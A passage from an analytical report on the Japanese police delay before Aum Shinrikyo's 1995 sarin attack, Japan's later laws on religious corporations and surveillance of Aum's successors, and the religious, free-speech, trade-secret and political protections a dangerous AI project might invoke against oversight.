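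On 15 March Aum had already tried to disrupt the investigation by spraying what it thought was botulinum toxin at Kasumigaseki station, near the MPD's headquarters, but nobody was hurt. In a car returning to Kamikuishiki after the dinner, Asahara asked for other ways to deal with the raid. Hideo Murai recalled that the earthquake had stopped the last raid and suggested releasing sarin on the subway. Asahara agreed, expecting a disaster on that scale to make the police give up. On the evening of 19 March Aum also set off a bomb outside the home of a sympathetic scholar and firebombed its own Tokyo headquarters to look like a victim.

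A summary by the Public Security Intelligence Agency likewise describes the attack as an attempt to prevent a raid. Aum had used sarin in Matsumoto without any such threat, and it was killing individual critics in December, so the attack does not show that the raid was a mistake. The danger in March arose because Aum expected a search while it still had its leaders, its chemists and the hidden ingredient.

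### Three choices

The police could have carried out a small search in late 1994, carried out a large one soon after the soil result or the *Yomiuri* report, or waited for better evidence, as they did. In the table, the small search involves at most 600 investigators, the number in the November plan, and the large one involves about 3,000.

| | Small search, late 1994 | Large search, December or January | Waiting until 22 March |
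|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Plant and sarin still there, but perhaps outside the warrant | Plant and much of the sarin still there, with warrants for each main site | Strong case over Kariya, but after two months of destruction |
| Officers' safety | Large stock of sarin and perhaps few suits | Large stock of sarin, with army suits if police asked in time | Most sarin gone, and 400 officers with training and army suits |
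| Leaks | Few people need to know | Several forces, prosecutors and the army need to know | Eleven weeks of press reports and rumours before the attack |
| Risk of provoking an attack | High if leaders stay free and keep the sarin | Lower if police take the sarin, high if the plan leaks | High, because Aum expects a raid and has time to act |

A small search would have been the easiest to keep secret and the quickest to arrange, and it might have been enough if it had covered Satyan 7. But if police had searched only the rooms connected with the nurse, they could have left with evidence of a confinement while Aum kept 20 litres of sarin and learned that it had little time left. Kakimi's colleagues may therefore have been right to reject a plan that began with such a search, though they had no better plan.

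A large search would have needed more preparation and put more officers in danger. 神 saw how quickly sarin could affect people without proper equipment. On 20 March a forensic officer wearing an ordinary mask collapsed while trying to photograph the liquid in a subway carriage. Aum might also have fought back, or harmed its own members, many of whom lived in the compound. But a large force could have separated the leaders from the chemicals and searched several buildings before anyone could move the evidence.

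Waiting gave police a stronger case for a warrant and time to train officers, and some evidence survived. In one building at Kamikuishiki, police and troops later found nearly 600 drums of ingredients for sarin. The follower assigned to witness the search refused to go in because it was too dangerous. But waiting would have been safe only if Aum had been unaware of the investigation or unable to act, and after 1 January it knew about the investigation and was able to act.

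The raid of 22 March also showed the limits of a search without arrests. Asahara remained free until 16 May. Before then, members tried to release cyanide gas at Shinjuku station in Tokyo, and on the day of his arrest a parcel bomb from Aum seriously injured someone at the Tokyo government's offices. If police had searched in December but left the leaders free, some of Aum's violence would probably have continued. But without its plant and most of its sarin, Aum would have found another large gas attack much harder.

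Given the evidence the police had at the time, their best choice was probably a large search in the first weeks of January. The soil result gave them grounds for one, and the newspaper report had ended the secrecy that was the main reason to wait. The choice was less clear in December, because secrecy still had some value and nobody had yet arranged protection for the officers. Officials could have spent that month borrowing protective suits and preparing warrants, to be ready to move quickly if Aum found out.

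They could also have made the delay less dangerous by watching Aum's leaders and warning its best-known critics about nerve agents. An earlier warning might have helped officers recognise that the January attack on Hiroyuki Nagaoka involved a nerve agent.

### Kakimi's defence and his critics

Kakimi blames the delay mainly on the weak evidence for arrests and on the MPD's late arrival. The weak evidence was a serious problem, as the attacks after 22 March confirm. But it explains why police could not be sure of detaining the leaders, not why they could not enter the buildings. Police eventually accepted the risk of leaving leaders at large when they searched on 22 March without having Asahara in custody.

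The MPD was much better equipped than the Yamanashi police, and a raid without it would have been harder. Yet on 24 February, before the MPD had a case, Kakimi's bureau decided to use 3,000 investigators in early March. It is unclear which forces would have supplied them. Either the bureau thought it could manage without the MPD, or it had a way to involve the MPD that did not depend on a crime in Tokyo.

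His other explanation is that the police did not foresee the danger. "We were completely behind," he told The Japan Times (2025). An officer who had worked on the case similarly told the journalist who later reviewed Kakimi's book that Aum had moved first and that nobody could have foreseen it.

The police could not have known the place or the date, but some people had foreseen such an attack. In January Kyle Olson, an American specialist on weapons of mass destruction, warned in the magazine *Marco Polo* that the Tokyo subway was vulnerable to poison gas, and that the people responsible for Matsumoto would attack on a larger scale next time. A similar concern had led the MPD to order its suits. Kakimi's bureau may not have connected that general danger with the timing of its raid.

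Critics think the police had enough information to act long before March. The reviewer wishes the police had raided in November 1994, when they first understood the situation. The journalist David Kaplan told Schreiber that the authorities had "failed at almost every turn". At meetings after the attack, Fujita several times saw Nagaoka say in tears that the families had warned the authorities.

The call for a raid in November is too demanding if it means the days just after the soil result, because the police had neither warrants nor protection for their officers. It is a much fairer criticism of the delay that followed. Kakimi told The Asahi Shimbun, "I feel responsible for our indecision," and now accepts that the police could have searched before they finished investigating, because they already suspected that Aum had sarin.

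## What Japan changed and how the new powers have been used

Between April 1995 and December 1999, Japan's parliament passed five laws in response to Aum. The courts also dissolved Aum as a religious corporation, using a power that had existed since 1951. Some of the new laws closed gaps, but others gave officials more powers when the main problem had been that they did not use the powers they already had.

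| Law | Failure it addressed | What it could have changed before the subway attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin ban, April 1995 | No offence of making or possessing sarin | Arrests at Satyan 7 without proof of a plan to kill |
| Amendments to the Religious Corporations Act, December 1995 | One prefecture supervised a national group and could not see its accounts | Earlier knowledge of Aum's wealth, but no entry without consent |
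| Police Act amendment, 1996 | Prefectural forces waited for a crime connected with their own territory | MPD detectives on the case by November 1994 |
| Wiretapping law, 1999 | Police had few witnesses inside Aum | Perhaps some evidence about the Sakamoto murders |
| Law on groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder, 1999 | No means of monitoring Aum after its dissolution | Nothing until officials could show that Aum had attacked Matsumoto |

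### Sarin, police borders and telephones

The sarin law banned making, importing, possessing and transferring the nerve agent. If it had existed in November 1994, the residue in the soil would have pointed to a crime at Satyan 7 itself, and police who found sarin there could have arrested those in charge. Takashi Kakimi's main explanation for the delay, that the evidence for arrests was weak, would then have been much less convincing.

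The 1996 amendment to the Police Act allowed a prefectural force to act outside its territory against organised crime that affected a wide area. It also let the NPA's commissioner-general tell forces how to divide such a case. This second power probably matters more, because forces could already lend each other officers in 1994 but nobody could make them. Under the amended Act, Takaji Kunimatsu could have assigned MPD detectives to Aum without waiting for a crime in Tokyo, although he would still have had to decide that Aum was urgent.

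The wiretapping law let police with a judge's warrant listen to telephone calls in cases involving drugs, guns, people-smuggling or organised murder. The Sakamoto case might have qualified by late 1990. The abduction of Kiyoshi Kariya would not have, because parliament added kidnapping to the list only in 2016. Wiretaps would also have missed much, since Aum's leaders often met in person. Asahara and his followers discussed the subway attack in a car, for example.

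### Dissolving the corporation

Within days of Asahara's arrest in May 1995, Yamanashi governor Ken Amano urged the education minister and the governor of Tokyo to seek a dissolution order against Aum, according to Mullins. The petition reached the Tokyo District Court on 30 June. After four months of closed hearings, the court ordered Aum's dissolution on 30 October. The Tokyo High Court upheld the order on 19 December, and the Supreme Court dismissed Aum's last appeal on 30 January 1996.

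The courts found that Aum had broken the law in a way that seriously harmed public welfare and had departed from a religious purpose, which are two of the grounds for dissolution in Article 81 of the Religious Corporations Act. According to the official summary of the Supreme Court's ruling, reprinted in Takeshi Kobayashi's legal commentary *宗教法人に対する解散命令と信教の自由* (1997), Aum's head and senior members used many believers to make sarin for mass murder, in a planned and organised way.

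The courts could therefore dissolve Aum without deciding who had released sarin on the subway, which took the criminal courts years to decide. They could do so even though sarin had been legal when Aum made it, because preparing to commit murder was already a crime.

Aum argued that the order violated the constitution's guarantee of religious freedom. The Supreme Court replied that a dissolution order removes a group's legal personality but does not forbid its members from practising their religion. It accepted that the order could still affect members, because a liquidator would dispose of the corporation's property, including places of worship. Judges therefore had to examine carefully whether the constitution permitted the order.

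In Aum's case, the Court found that the order addressed only the secular side of the corporation and was not meant to interfere with belief. It considered removing Aum's legal personality a necessary and appropriate response to what Aum had done. The order might indirectly make worship harder in practice, but the Court did not think this serious enough to make the order unconstitutional.

Calling the effect "indirect" may understate what happened to members who lived and worshipped in the same buildings. But the Court did not treat the effect as trivial, and requiring dissolution to be necessary gives other religious groups some protection. For example, a group whose members had committed a minor offence could argue that a fine or a prosecution would be enough.

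Aum kept control of its property for more than five months after the petition. According to Kisala, it tried to transfer assets to affiliated corporations, but the court blocked the transfers. Mullins reports that a court also froze Aum's assets in mid-December because of the growing number of compensation claims. The Religious Corporations Act itself had no procedure for freezing a group's property while a dissolution case was pending. In December 2023, parliament passed a special law that requires certain religious corporations facing such a case to give notice before they sell land or buildings.

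### Amending the Religious Corporations Act

The December 1995 amendments transferred responsibility for groups active in more than one prefecture to the Ministry of Education. Religious corporations had to file a list of officers, an inventory of property and, in most cases, accounts within four months of the end of each financial year. Members and others with a legitimate interest gained the right to see these documents. A new article, 78-2, allowed the supervising authority to demand reports and question a corporation's officers if it suspected grounds for dissolution.

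Suspicion is a much lower standard than the proof a court needs to dissolve a corporation. The Sakamoto family's disappearance, the badge in their flat and the complaints from followers' families might have been enough for the ministry to start asking questions in 1990. The ministry would have been responsible for Aum's activities in Shizuoka, Yamanashi and Kumamoto as well as Tokyo. But the questions had to concern how the corporation managed its affairs, and the threat of a small fine would have been very unlikely to get honest answers from Aum's leaders, who had already killed to hide one death.

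The amendments suited Aum poorly, partly because many politicians were thinking of Soka Gakkai. In a Catholic newspaper article that Kisala reprints, Shinji Sakai recalled that the government's advisory committee had not intended to revise the Act when it began work in April 1995. Its position changed from July, when an opposition party supported by Soka Gakkai made large gains in the upper house election. During the debate, the governing Liberal Democratic Party tried to summon Soka Gakkai's leader, Daisaku Ikeda, to parliament.

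Soka Gakkai's president, Einosuke Akiya, told foreign correspondents that leading politicians had openly said the bill was meant to curb his organisation. Akiya had a stake in the matter, but Kisala also thought the amendments seemed aimed more at Soka Gakkai than at groups like Aum.

### The commission's refusal in 1997

The government also tried to use the Subversive Activities Prevention Act of 1952, a law against political violence that parliament had aimed at communists. The government had never applied the Act to an organisation. An order under it would have stopped Aum's members from recruiting, raising funds and publishing their teachings. Kisala warned that even publicly opposing the order might count as illegal support for a subversive group.

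Prime Minister Tomiichi Murayama belonged to the Socialist Party, which had long opposed the Act. He first said he would not use it against Aum, but within days he called the decision a legal question and left it to the authorities. The Public Security Intelligence Agency began hearings in January 1996. Asahara argued at one of them that Aum was no longer dangerous. In July the Agency asked the Public Security Examination Commission to apply the Act.

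To succeed, the Agency had to show that Aum's violence was political and that Aum was likely to commit more. Kiyokazu Torii, whom Mullins cites, argued that Aum had killed to protect its legal status, which was not a political aim. He also doubted that more violence was likely, because Asahara and his closest associates were in custody and the group was bankrupt.

On 31 January 1997 the Commission unanimously rejected the Agency's application, finding insufficient evidence of future danger. (Mullins gives the year as 1996, but the Agency had not yet applied by January 1996.) The arrests and the dissolution had each weakened Aum, which made future danger harder to prove. The decision was reasonable on the evidence, but it left the authorities with no special power to monitor the remaining members.

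Mullins reports that critics suspected the Agency of making the attempt because it was looking for a new purpose after the Cold War, when its staff had fallen from 2,000 to 1,750 and more cuts seemed likely. He found the parallel with the pre-war Special Police disconcerting, because they too had used a law aimed at communists against religious groups.

### Surveillance under the 1999 law

The 1999 law let the authorities monitor Aum without proving that more violence was likely. It applies to a group whose members have committed indiscriminate mass murder as part of the group's activities. The Commission can place such a group under surveillance for up to three years if it still needs to know what the group is doing and one of several other conditions holds, for example that the person behind the killings still influences the group.

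A group under surveillance must report its members, property and other details to the Agency every three months. Agency officers can inspect its premises, and obstructing them is an offence. The Commission can also impose a recurrence-prevention order for up to six months, which may close buildings or stop the group from accepting gifts. It can do so if the group is dangerous, or if incomplete reports or obstructed inspections make the danger hard to assess.

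These powers would have been very useful at Kamikuishiki, but they would not have applied to Aum before June 1994. Even after the Matsumoto attack, the Agency would first have had to show that Aum was responsible. By the time officials had enough evidence to show this, the police would have had more than enough for a search warrant. The law was a response to what remained of Aum, and it does little about a group that has not yet attacked anyone.

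The Commission placed Aum under surveillance on 28 January 2000 and has renewed the surveillance eight times. The Public Security Intelligence Agency identifies three main successor groups: Aleph, a smaller group around a member called Yamada, and Hikari no Wa ("Circle of Light"). The Agency accuses Hikari no Wa of hiding its devotion to Asahara. Between January 2024 and the end of October 2026, the Agency inspected the successors' premises 106 times. On 27 October, nine officers spent more than seven hours in an Aleph building in Yokohama, which the Agency had by then inspected 27 times.

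Inspectors do not always learn much. The Agency's annual review describes members ignoring questions, delaying before they open the door and filming the officers. The Commission concluded in September 2026 that inspections could not accurately show how dangerous Aleph was while the group withheld so much information.

### Eight orders against Aleph

In October 2021 the Agency requested a recurrence-prevention order against Aleph for the first time, but withdrew the request after Aleph submitted a report. The Agency applied again in January 2023 and obtained a six-month order that March. The Commission has issued another every six months since.

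The eighth, dated 4 September 2026, bars Aleph from using all or part of 15 sites and from accepting gifts between 21 September 2026 and 20 March 2027. According to the Commission, Aleph had failed to report members under 20, lay members, three sites, eight businesses and at least ten bank accounts. It had also left out Asahara's second son and widow, whom the Commission considers officers and members of the group.

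The son denies this. *Ex-Aum Leader's 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that he sued the government over the Agency's attempt to inspect his home and told the court that he had never belonged to Aleph. The Commission accepted the Agency's evidence that he was a member. If he is right, the Agency tried to use powers over a group to enter a non-member's home, whereas the Commission's finding would mean that Aleph concealed one of its leaders for years.

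Complete reports also matter because Aleph owes compensation to victims of Aum's crimes. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Aleph, Aum Supreme Truth Cult’s Successor, Fails to Report ¥700 Million* (2025) describes an Agency investigation into assets that Aleph appeared to have moved to linked companies, partly through loans. The Agency estimated that about 700 million yen had gone unreported and suspected that Aleph wanted to keep the money from the victims.

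Each order lasts six months, but together the eight will have restricted Aleph for four years. The Commission can issue an order if it finds that missing information makes the danger hard to judge, even without evidence that Aleph is planning an attack. Aleph can therefore avoid an order by supplying the information, as the withdrawn request of 2021 shows, but the Commission can also close a place of worship over incomplete paperwork. In a statement accompanying the latest order, the Commission acknowledged the serious effect on basic rights and said that full reporting by Aleph mattered most.

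On 2 November 2026 the Agency applied for a ninth renewal of surveillance, as the current term ends on 31 January 2027. It also asked the Commission to make the groups explain how they raise money and receive gifts. The Agency argues that Asahara still has "absolute influence" over all three groups, although the government executed him in 2018. It also cites the fears of people living near the groups' buildings. Those fears are understandable after the Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks, but they are not evidence of what the groups intend to do.

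### The Unification Church and the questioning power

The surveillance of Aum's successors shows that officials are now willing to act against a group that has already committed mass murder. Their power to question religious corporations is a better test of whether their wider reluctance ended, because they could use it against a group that had killed nobody. Officials first used this power in November 2022, according to Jiji Press, almost 27 years after parliament created it. They used it to question the Unification Church, a movement founded in South Korea that now calls itself the Family Federation for World Peace and Unification.

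Officials had grounds for suspicion much earlier. According to the Tokyo High Court, the press criticized followers in the 1980s for exploiting people's spiritual fears to sell goods. Lawyers formed a national network against the practice in 1987. In May 1994 a court in Fukuoka ordered the Church to compensate victims, and other courts later did the same. Between 2007 and 2009 courts convicted several followers of intimidating customers into buying seals and other goods. In June 2009 police arrested followers and searched premises connected with the Church.

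The police had therefore been willing to search, but the ministry responsible for the Church did not use its power to ask questions. Officials doubted whether wrongs that led only to civil damages counted as breaking the law under Article 81. The law was unclear on this point, so reluctance is a less certain explanation for the ministry's inaction. But the ministry needed only suspicion to ask questions under Article 78-2, and by 2009 some followers had criminal convictions. The Church issued new rules on fundraising that year, which may have persuaded officials to leave it alone.

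The law had not changed when the government finally acted. On 8 July 2022 a man shot dead the former prime minister Shinzo Abe. He reportedly told investigators that he blamed the Church for his mother's bankruptcy and thought Abe was close to the Church. His mother had donated at least 100 million yen. On 17 October a Consumer Affairs Agency panel recommended using the questioning power, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida said the same day that the government would use it. He told parliament on 18 October that civil wrongs could not justify dissolution, but reversed his position the next day.

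The ministry demanded reports seven times between November 2022 and July 2023. The Church answered only some of the questions, and the Tokyo District Court fined its president 100,000 yen. He appealed, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court settled the uncertainty by holding that civil wrongs did count as breaking the law. The Court reasoned that the test was still strict enough because the wrongs must also clearly do considerable harm to public welfare.

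The ministry petitioned for the Church's dissolution on 13 October 2023. As officials prepared that case, the Tokyo District Court disclosed that in 2006 it had thrown away its records of Aum's dissolution. The Supreme Court's published ruling survived, but the government could no longer consult the full file of the best-known earlier case.

The district court ordered the Church's dissolution in March 2025, and the order took effect when the Tokyo High Court upheld it on 4 March 2026. On 22 June the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the Church's appeal, applying the reasoning it had used for Aum. It found that followers had unlawfully solicited donations between 1973 and 2022, and that the Church had set targets they could not meet by acceptable methods. The Church had taken no effective steps to stop the solicitation. The Court thought no milder measure would work, and members could still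 practise their religion without a corporation.

The dissolution of the Unification Church was the first based on civil wrongs that the Supreme Court had finalised, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Upholds Order to Dissolve Unification Church* (2026). The case took two years and eight months from petition to final ruling, compared with seven months for Aum. The liquidation of the Church's assets continues.

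*Japan's Supreme Court Confirms the Dissolution of the Unification Church* (Introvigne, 2026) called the ruling rapid and thinly reasoned, and argued that political pressure and media hostility had shaped the case. The Court also rejected the Church's complaint that the High Court had decided its appeal without a public hearing. That complaint deserves some sympathy, since the order dissolved a 62-year-old corporation. The charge of haste is less persuasive, because the case went through three levels of court over nearly three years.

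Introvigne's point about the lower threshold is stronger. Aum had made nerve gas for mass murder, while the case against the Church concerned money and emotional harm. But the ruling relies on decades of organised wrongdoing, so it would be hard to use against a group with a few dishonest fundraisers.

In July 2026 the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which handles religious affairs for the ministry, sent the ruling to every prefecture. It asked officials to routinely gather information about religious corporations and to work with the consumer centres that receive complaints. This is close to what the families of Aum's members needed in 1989, when their complaints had no formal place in the certification procedure. The request gives officials no new powers, and it came only after the courts had removed most of the legal risk.

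### New laws or better enforcement?

The lawyer Hiroshi Hirata argued that Japan needed to enforce its existing law against Aum and did not need new law. Much of the evidence supports him. The police already had grounds for warrants, the courts dissolved Aum under the original Act, and officials left the new questioning power unused for a generation.

His argument is weaker on sarin and police jurisdiction, because possessing sarin was legal in 1994 and the NPA could not order MPD detectives to join an investigation outside Tokyo. Better enforcement would have reduced both problems but not eliminated them.

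Defenders of the other reforms thought religious groups should accept more scrutiny in return for their privileges. Kenji Okamoto, who spoke for the central organisation of Shinto shrines, disliked the Religious Corporations Act but supported the 1995 amendments. He told parliament that even a partial revision was welcome if it helped control antisocial groups, and that the right to religious freedom required an effort to self-regulate. Newspaper surveys after the subway attack found that most of the public also wanted the authorities to have more freedom to monitor dangerous groups.

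Mullins saw this as a shift from protecting religious freedom towards protecting the public from religion. Baffelli and Reader, who describe the earlier consensus in favour of religious freedom, also thought religious groups lost some of their freedom because of the Aum affair. Akiya objected in particular to routine supervision of every religious corporation because of one aberrant group.

The changes have probably harmed ordinary religious groups less than Akiya feared. These groups have to file documents every year, but for almost 27 years the ministry did not question any of them under Article 78-2. Aleph's members have lost much more, including the use of buildings and the right to give money to their group. The civil-liberties objection is therefore strongest for Aleph's members, with whom the public has least sympathy, and the Commission's six-monthly review is an important protection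 for them. The review would protect them better if the Commission regularly asked whether Aleph was still dangerous as well as whether its reports were complete.

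## Legal and ideological protections an AI project could claim

Aum's main protection was its status as a religion. A dangerous AI project could also claim religious freedom, but it could instead invoke free speech or trade secrecy, or rely on the support of a government that wants its products. American law matters most because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies and because American law protects speech more strongly than European or Japanese law.

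### Religion

In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer working on self-driving cars at Google, founded a church called Way of the Future. In papers it gave the US Internal Revenue Service, the church described its mission as "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", according to TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI*.

The church dissolved at the end of 2020, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). Levandowski revived it in 2023, and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) put its following at a couple of thousand people. He said engineers were creating things that could "see everything, be everywhere, know everything", but his practical aims were modest. He wanted to help people understand AI and have more say in its use, according to CathNews' *Former Google engineer's AI church* (2023).

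Epstein writes in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Levandowski filed all the paperwork needed to register a church with the IRS, but The Drive reported that he had not yet asked for tax-exempt status. US law exempts churches from income tax without an application and does not require annual returns from them, so this difference matters less than it seems. An American official may never have to make a decision about an AI church, whereas Tokyo's governor had to make one about Aum before it received any tax advantages.

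A 1984 law, section 7611 of the tax code, also limits when the IRS may look into a church's taxes. A senior Treasury official must first record facts that give reason to believe the church does not qualify for exemption or owes tax. The IRS must then explain its concerns in writing, offer a meeting before it examines the books, and normally finish within two years.

These limits do not apply to criminal investigations or to the taxes of anyone other than the church. If an AI church set up a separate company to train models, the IRS could audit the company as usual, and police with a warrant could search both the company and the church. But in 2009 a federal court in Minnesota refused to enforce an IRS summons against a church because the official who approved the inquiry was not senior enough. The IRS could have fixed this by having a more senior official approve it, but an official who wanted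 to avoid investigating churches altogether could cite the ruling.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects religious practice as well as belief, within limits. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court held that believers must obey neutral laws that apply to everyone. Congress responded in 1993 with a stricter test for federal action. If a federal rule substantially burdens sincere religious practice, the government must show that it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. A church that trained models as an act of worship could use this test to challenge a federal licensing rule, but it would probably lose if the government could show a specific danger.

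Courts may ask whether a religious claimant is sincere, but not whether their belief is true. An official could investigate whether the founder of an AI church really worshipped AI or just wanted a tax break, but could not reject the church on the grounds that a computer cannot be a god.

The European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to limit religious practice when necessary for public safety or to protect other people's rights. The Aum case showed that Japan's rules for religious corporations do not restrict criminal investigation.

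### Computer code and model weights

Software developers often say that "code is speech", an idea that goes back to cases about encryption in the 1990s. US export rules then required a licence to publish encryption software online, and Daniel Bernstein, a professor who wanted to publish his own program, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the rules violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case but never did, so the most famous ruling on the subject is not a binding precedent.

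In February 2026, the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, reviewed this history in a case about files for 3D-printing guns. It distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, the version a computer runs.

| Case | Code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (1999, withdrawn) | Encryption source code | Expressive, because cryptographers used it to exchange ideas |
| *Junger* (2000) | Encryption source code | Protected, but the government may regulate what the code does |
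| *Corley* (2001) | Source and object code for unlocking DVDs | Protected between programmers, but the ban on distributing it stood |
| *Defense Distributed* (2026) | Files for 3D-printed guns | Covered only if the particular use expresses ideas; complaint dismissed |

Under the Third Circuit's test, the person claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. A judge considers the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and why. The court noted that laws against distributing ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional. It did not decide whether the gun files were speech, because the company had not explained clearly enough what the files did.

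In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether code that communicates something is covered "without more". The Supreme Court docket *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) lists New Jersey's opposition, filed on 25 November, but no decision yet.

An AI project could claim that the First Amendment protects its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the First Amendment does not cover weights because they work only as instructions to a machine, whereas programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other.

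That is probably right for most uses, but "only" goes too far. Researchers study weights to find out how models work, and they publish altered weights so others can check their results. Under the Third Circuit's test, a researcher who shared weights for this purpose would have a better claim than a company that sold the same weights to customers who just wanted to run them. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also connects the question to this distinction between expressive and functional uses.

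Even if courts decided that publishing weights was speech, the government could still restrict it. The *Junger* and *Corley* courts chose a middle standard, under which a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban on releasing a model that could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent might well meet that standard, but a ban on models that criticise the government would fail because it aims to suppress ideas.

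Officials could mistakenly treat "code is speech" as a general immunity. A search warrant can cover weights stored on a company's server whether or not publishing them would be speech. When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search of a student newspaper in 1978, it told judges to apply the warrant rules with particular care where the material might be protected expression. Like the instruction in Japan's Religious Corporations Act to respect religious customs, this requirement governs how officials search, but a nervous official could read it as a reason not to search.

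### What a model produces

Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In 2025 a federal court in Orlando considered a lawsuit by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. The judge was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to a brief by FIRE, a free-speech organisation that disputes the ruling. But the company could rely on its users' right to receive the output, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*.

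Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reports that the parties settled, so no higher court reviewed the question. OpenAI has raised a similar defence in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has asked the court to reject that defence.

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) makes two arguments for protecting AI output. The first is that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. The second is that a company makes expressive choices when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and builds its guardrails, much as an editor does when choosing what to print.

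Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, bases the second argument on how Anthropic trains its Claude models. Anthropic's staff write a "constitution" describing the values they want Claude to have and use it in training. Özden compares this with a 2023 case in which the US Supreme Court treated a designer's wedding websites as pure speech because their words and pictures would convey a message.

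If courts accept this argument, the developers with the strongest ideologies may get the most protection, because the more deliberately a company builds its views into a model, the more the model's answers look like the company's own speech. But the protection would cover only what the model says. If a model broke into a hospital's computers, the break-in would not count as speech just because the developer had trained its values into the model.

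Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make realistic fake nude images of real people, shows how unsettled the law is. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on free-speech grounds days before the ban took effect on 1 August 2026. A federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October an appeals court suspended the ban while xAI appealed, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

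The appeals court's one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It therefore gives officials in other states little basis for concluding that they cannot regulate AI images. They would be right to worry about lawsuits, though, since a company facing a penalty of up to $500,000 has a good reason to sue.

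Lawmakers have more freedom to restrict speech in Europe and Japan. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict expression when necessary and proportionate. Japan's constitution forbids censorship, but Japanese courts have accepted limits on speech for the public welfare.

### Commercial secrecy

Trade-secret law bars competitors and departing employees from taking a company's confidential information. It does not let a company refuse a warrant or court order, although a judge can keep the material out of public files. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, which protects companies but may also make officials wary of asking for such information.

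Since 2016, US law has also protected employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who thinks a project is dangerous but legal does not have this protection.

The more common problem is that outsiders see a company's evidence only if the company agrees to show it. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

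METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

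Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If very fast AI progress is dangerous, publishing a recipe for it could make the danger worse. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration mattered. Readers also cannot check the estimate, which Lorica notes ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

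The missing evidence also bears on a judgement about safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason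 not to publish the material but did not prevent the company from sharing it with the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the better argument on this point. Tax inspectors and courts routinely handle commercial secrets, and in the EU the AI Act allows the European Commission to demand information about general-purpose models and requires its staff to keep it confidential. Anthropic could reasonably ask how the committee would prevent leaks, but that is a question about safeguards.

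Anthropic gave evaluators access and let them criticise it publicly, whereas Aum refused to admit even health inspectors at Kameido. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withhold it. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

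Laws that force companies to publish such information face their own free-speech objection, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) identifies California as an early test of whether states can require AI companies to disclose information. The objection is weaker against a demand for documents in a particular investigation than against a general duty to publish.

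### Political and national-security patronage

No general rule of US law exempts an AI company from investigation because the government needs its products. Powerful allies can still help, because prosecutors may decline to bring a case and the president can pardon federal crimes. Religion Watch notes that Donald Trump pardoned Levandowski after prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets. That pardon had nothing to do with his church. Presidential pardons do not cover future crimes or offences under state law.

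Military and intelligence projects can be harder for outsiders to oversee. An inspector without a security clearance cannot enter a classified project, and the US government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. As a result, the agency that wants a system may be the only one able to say that it is dangerous.

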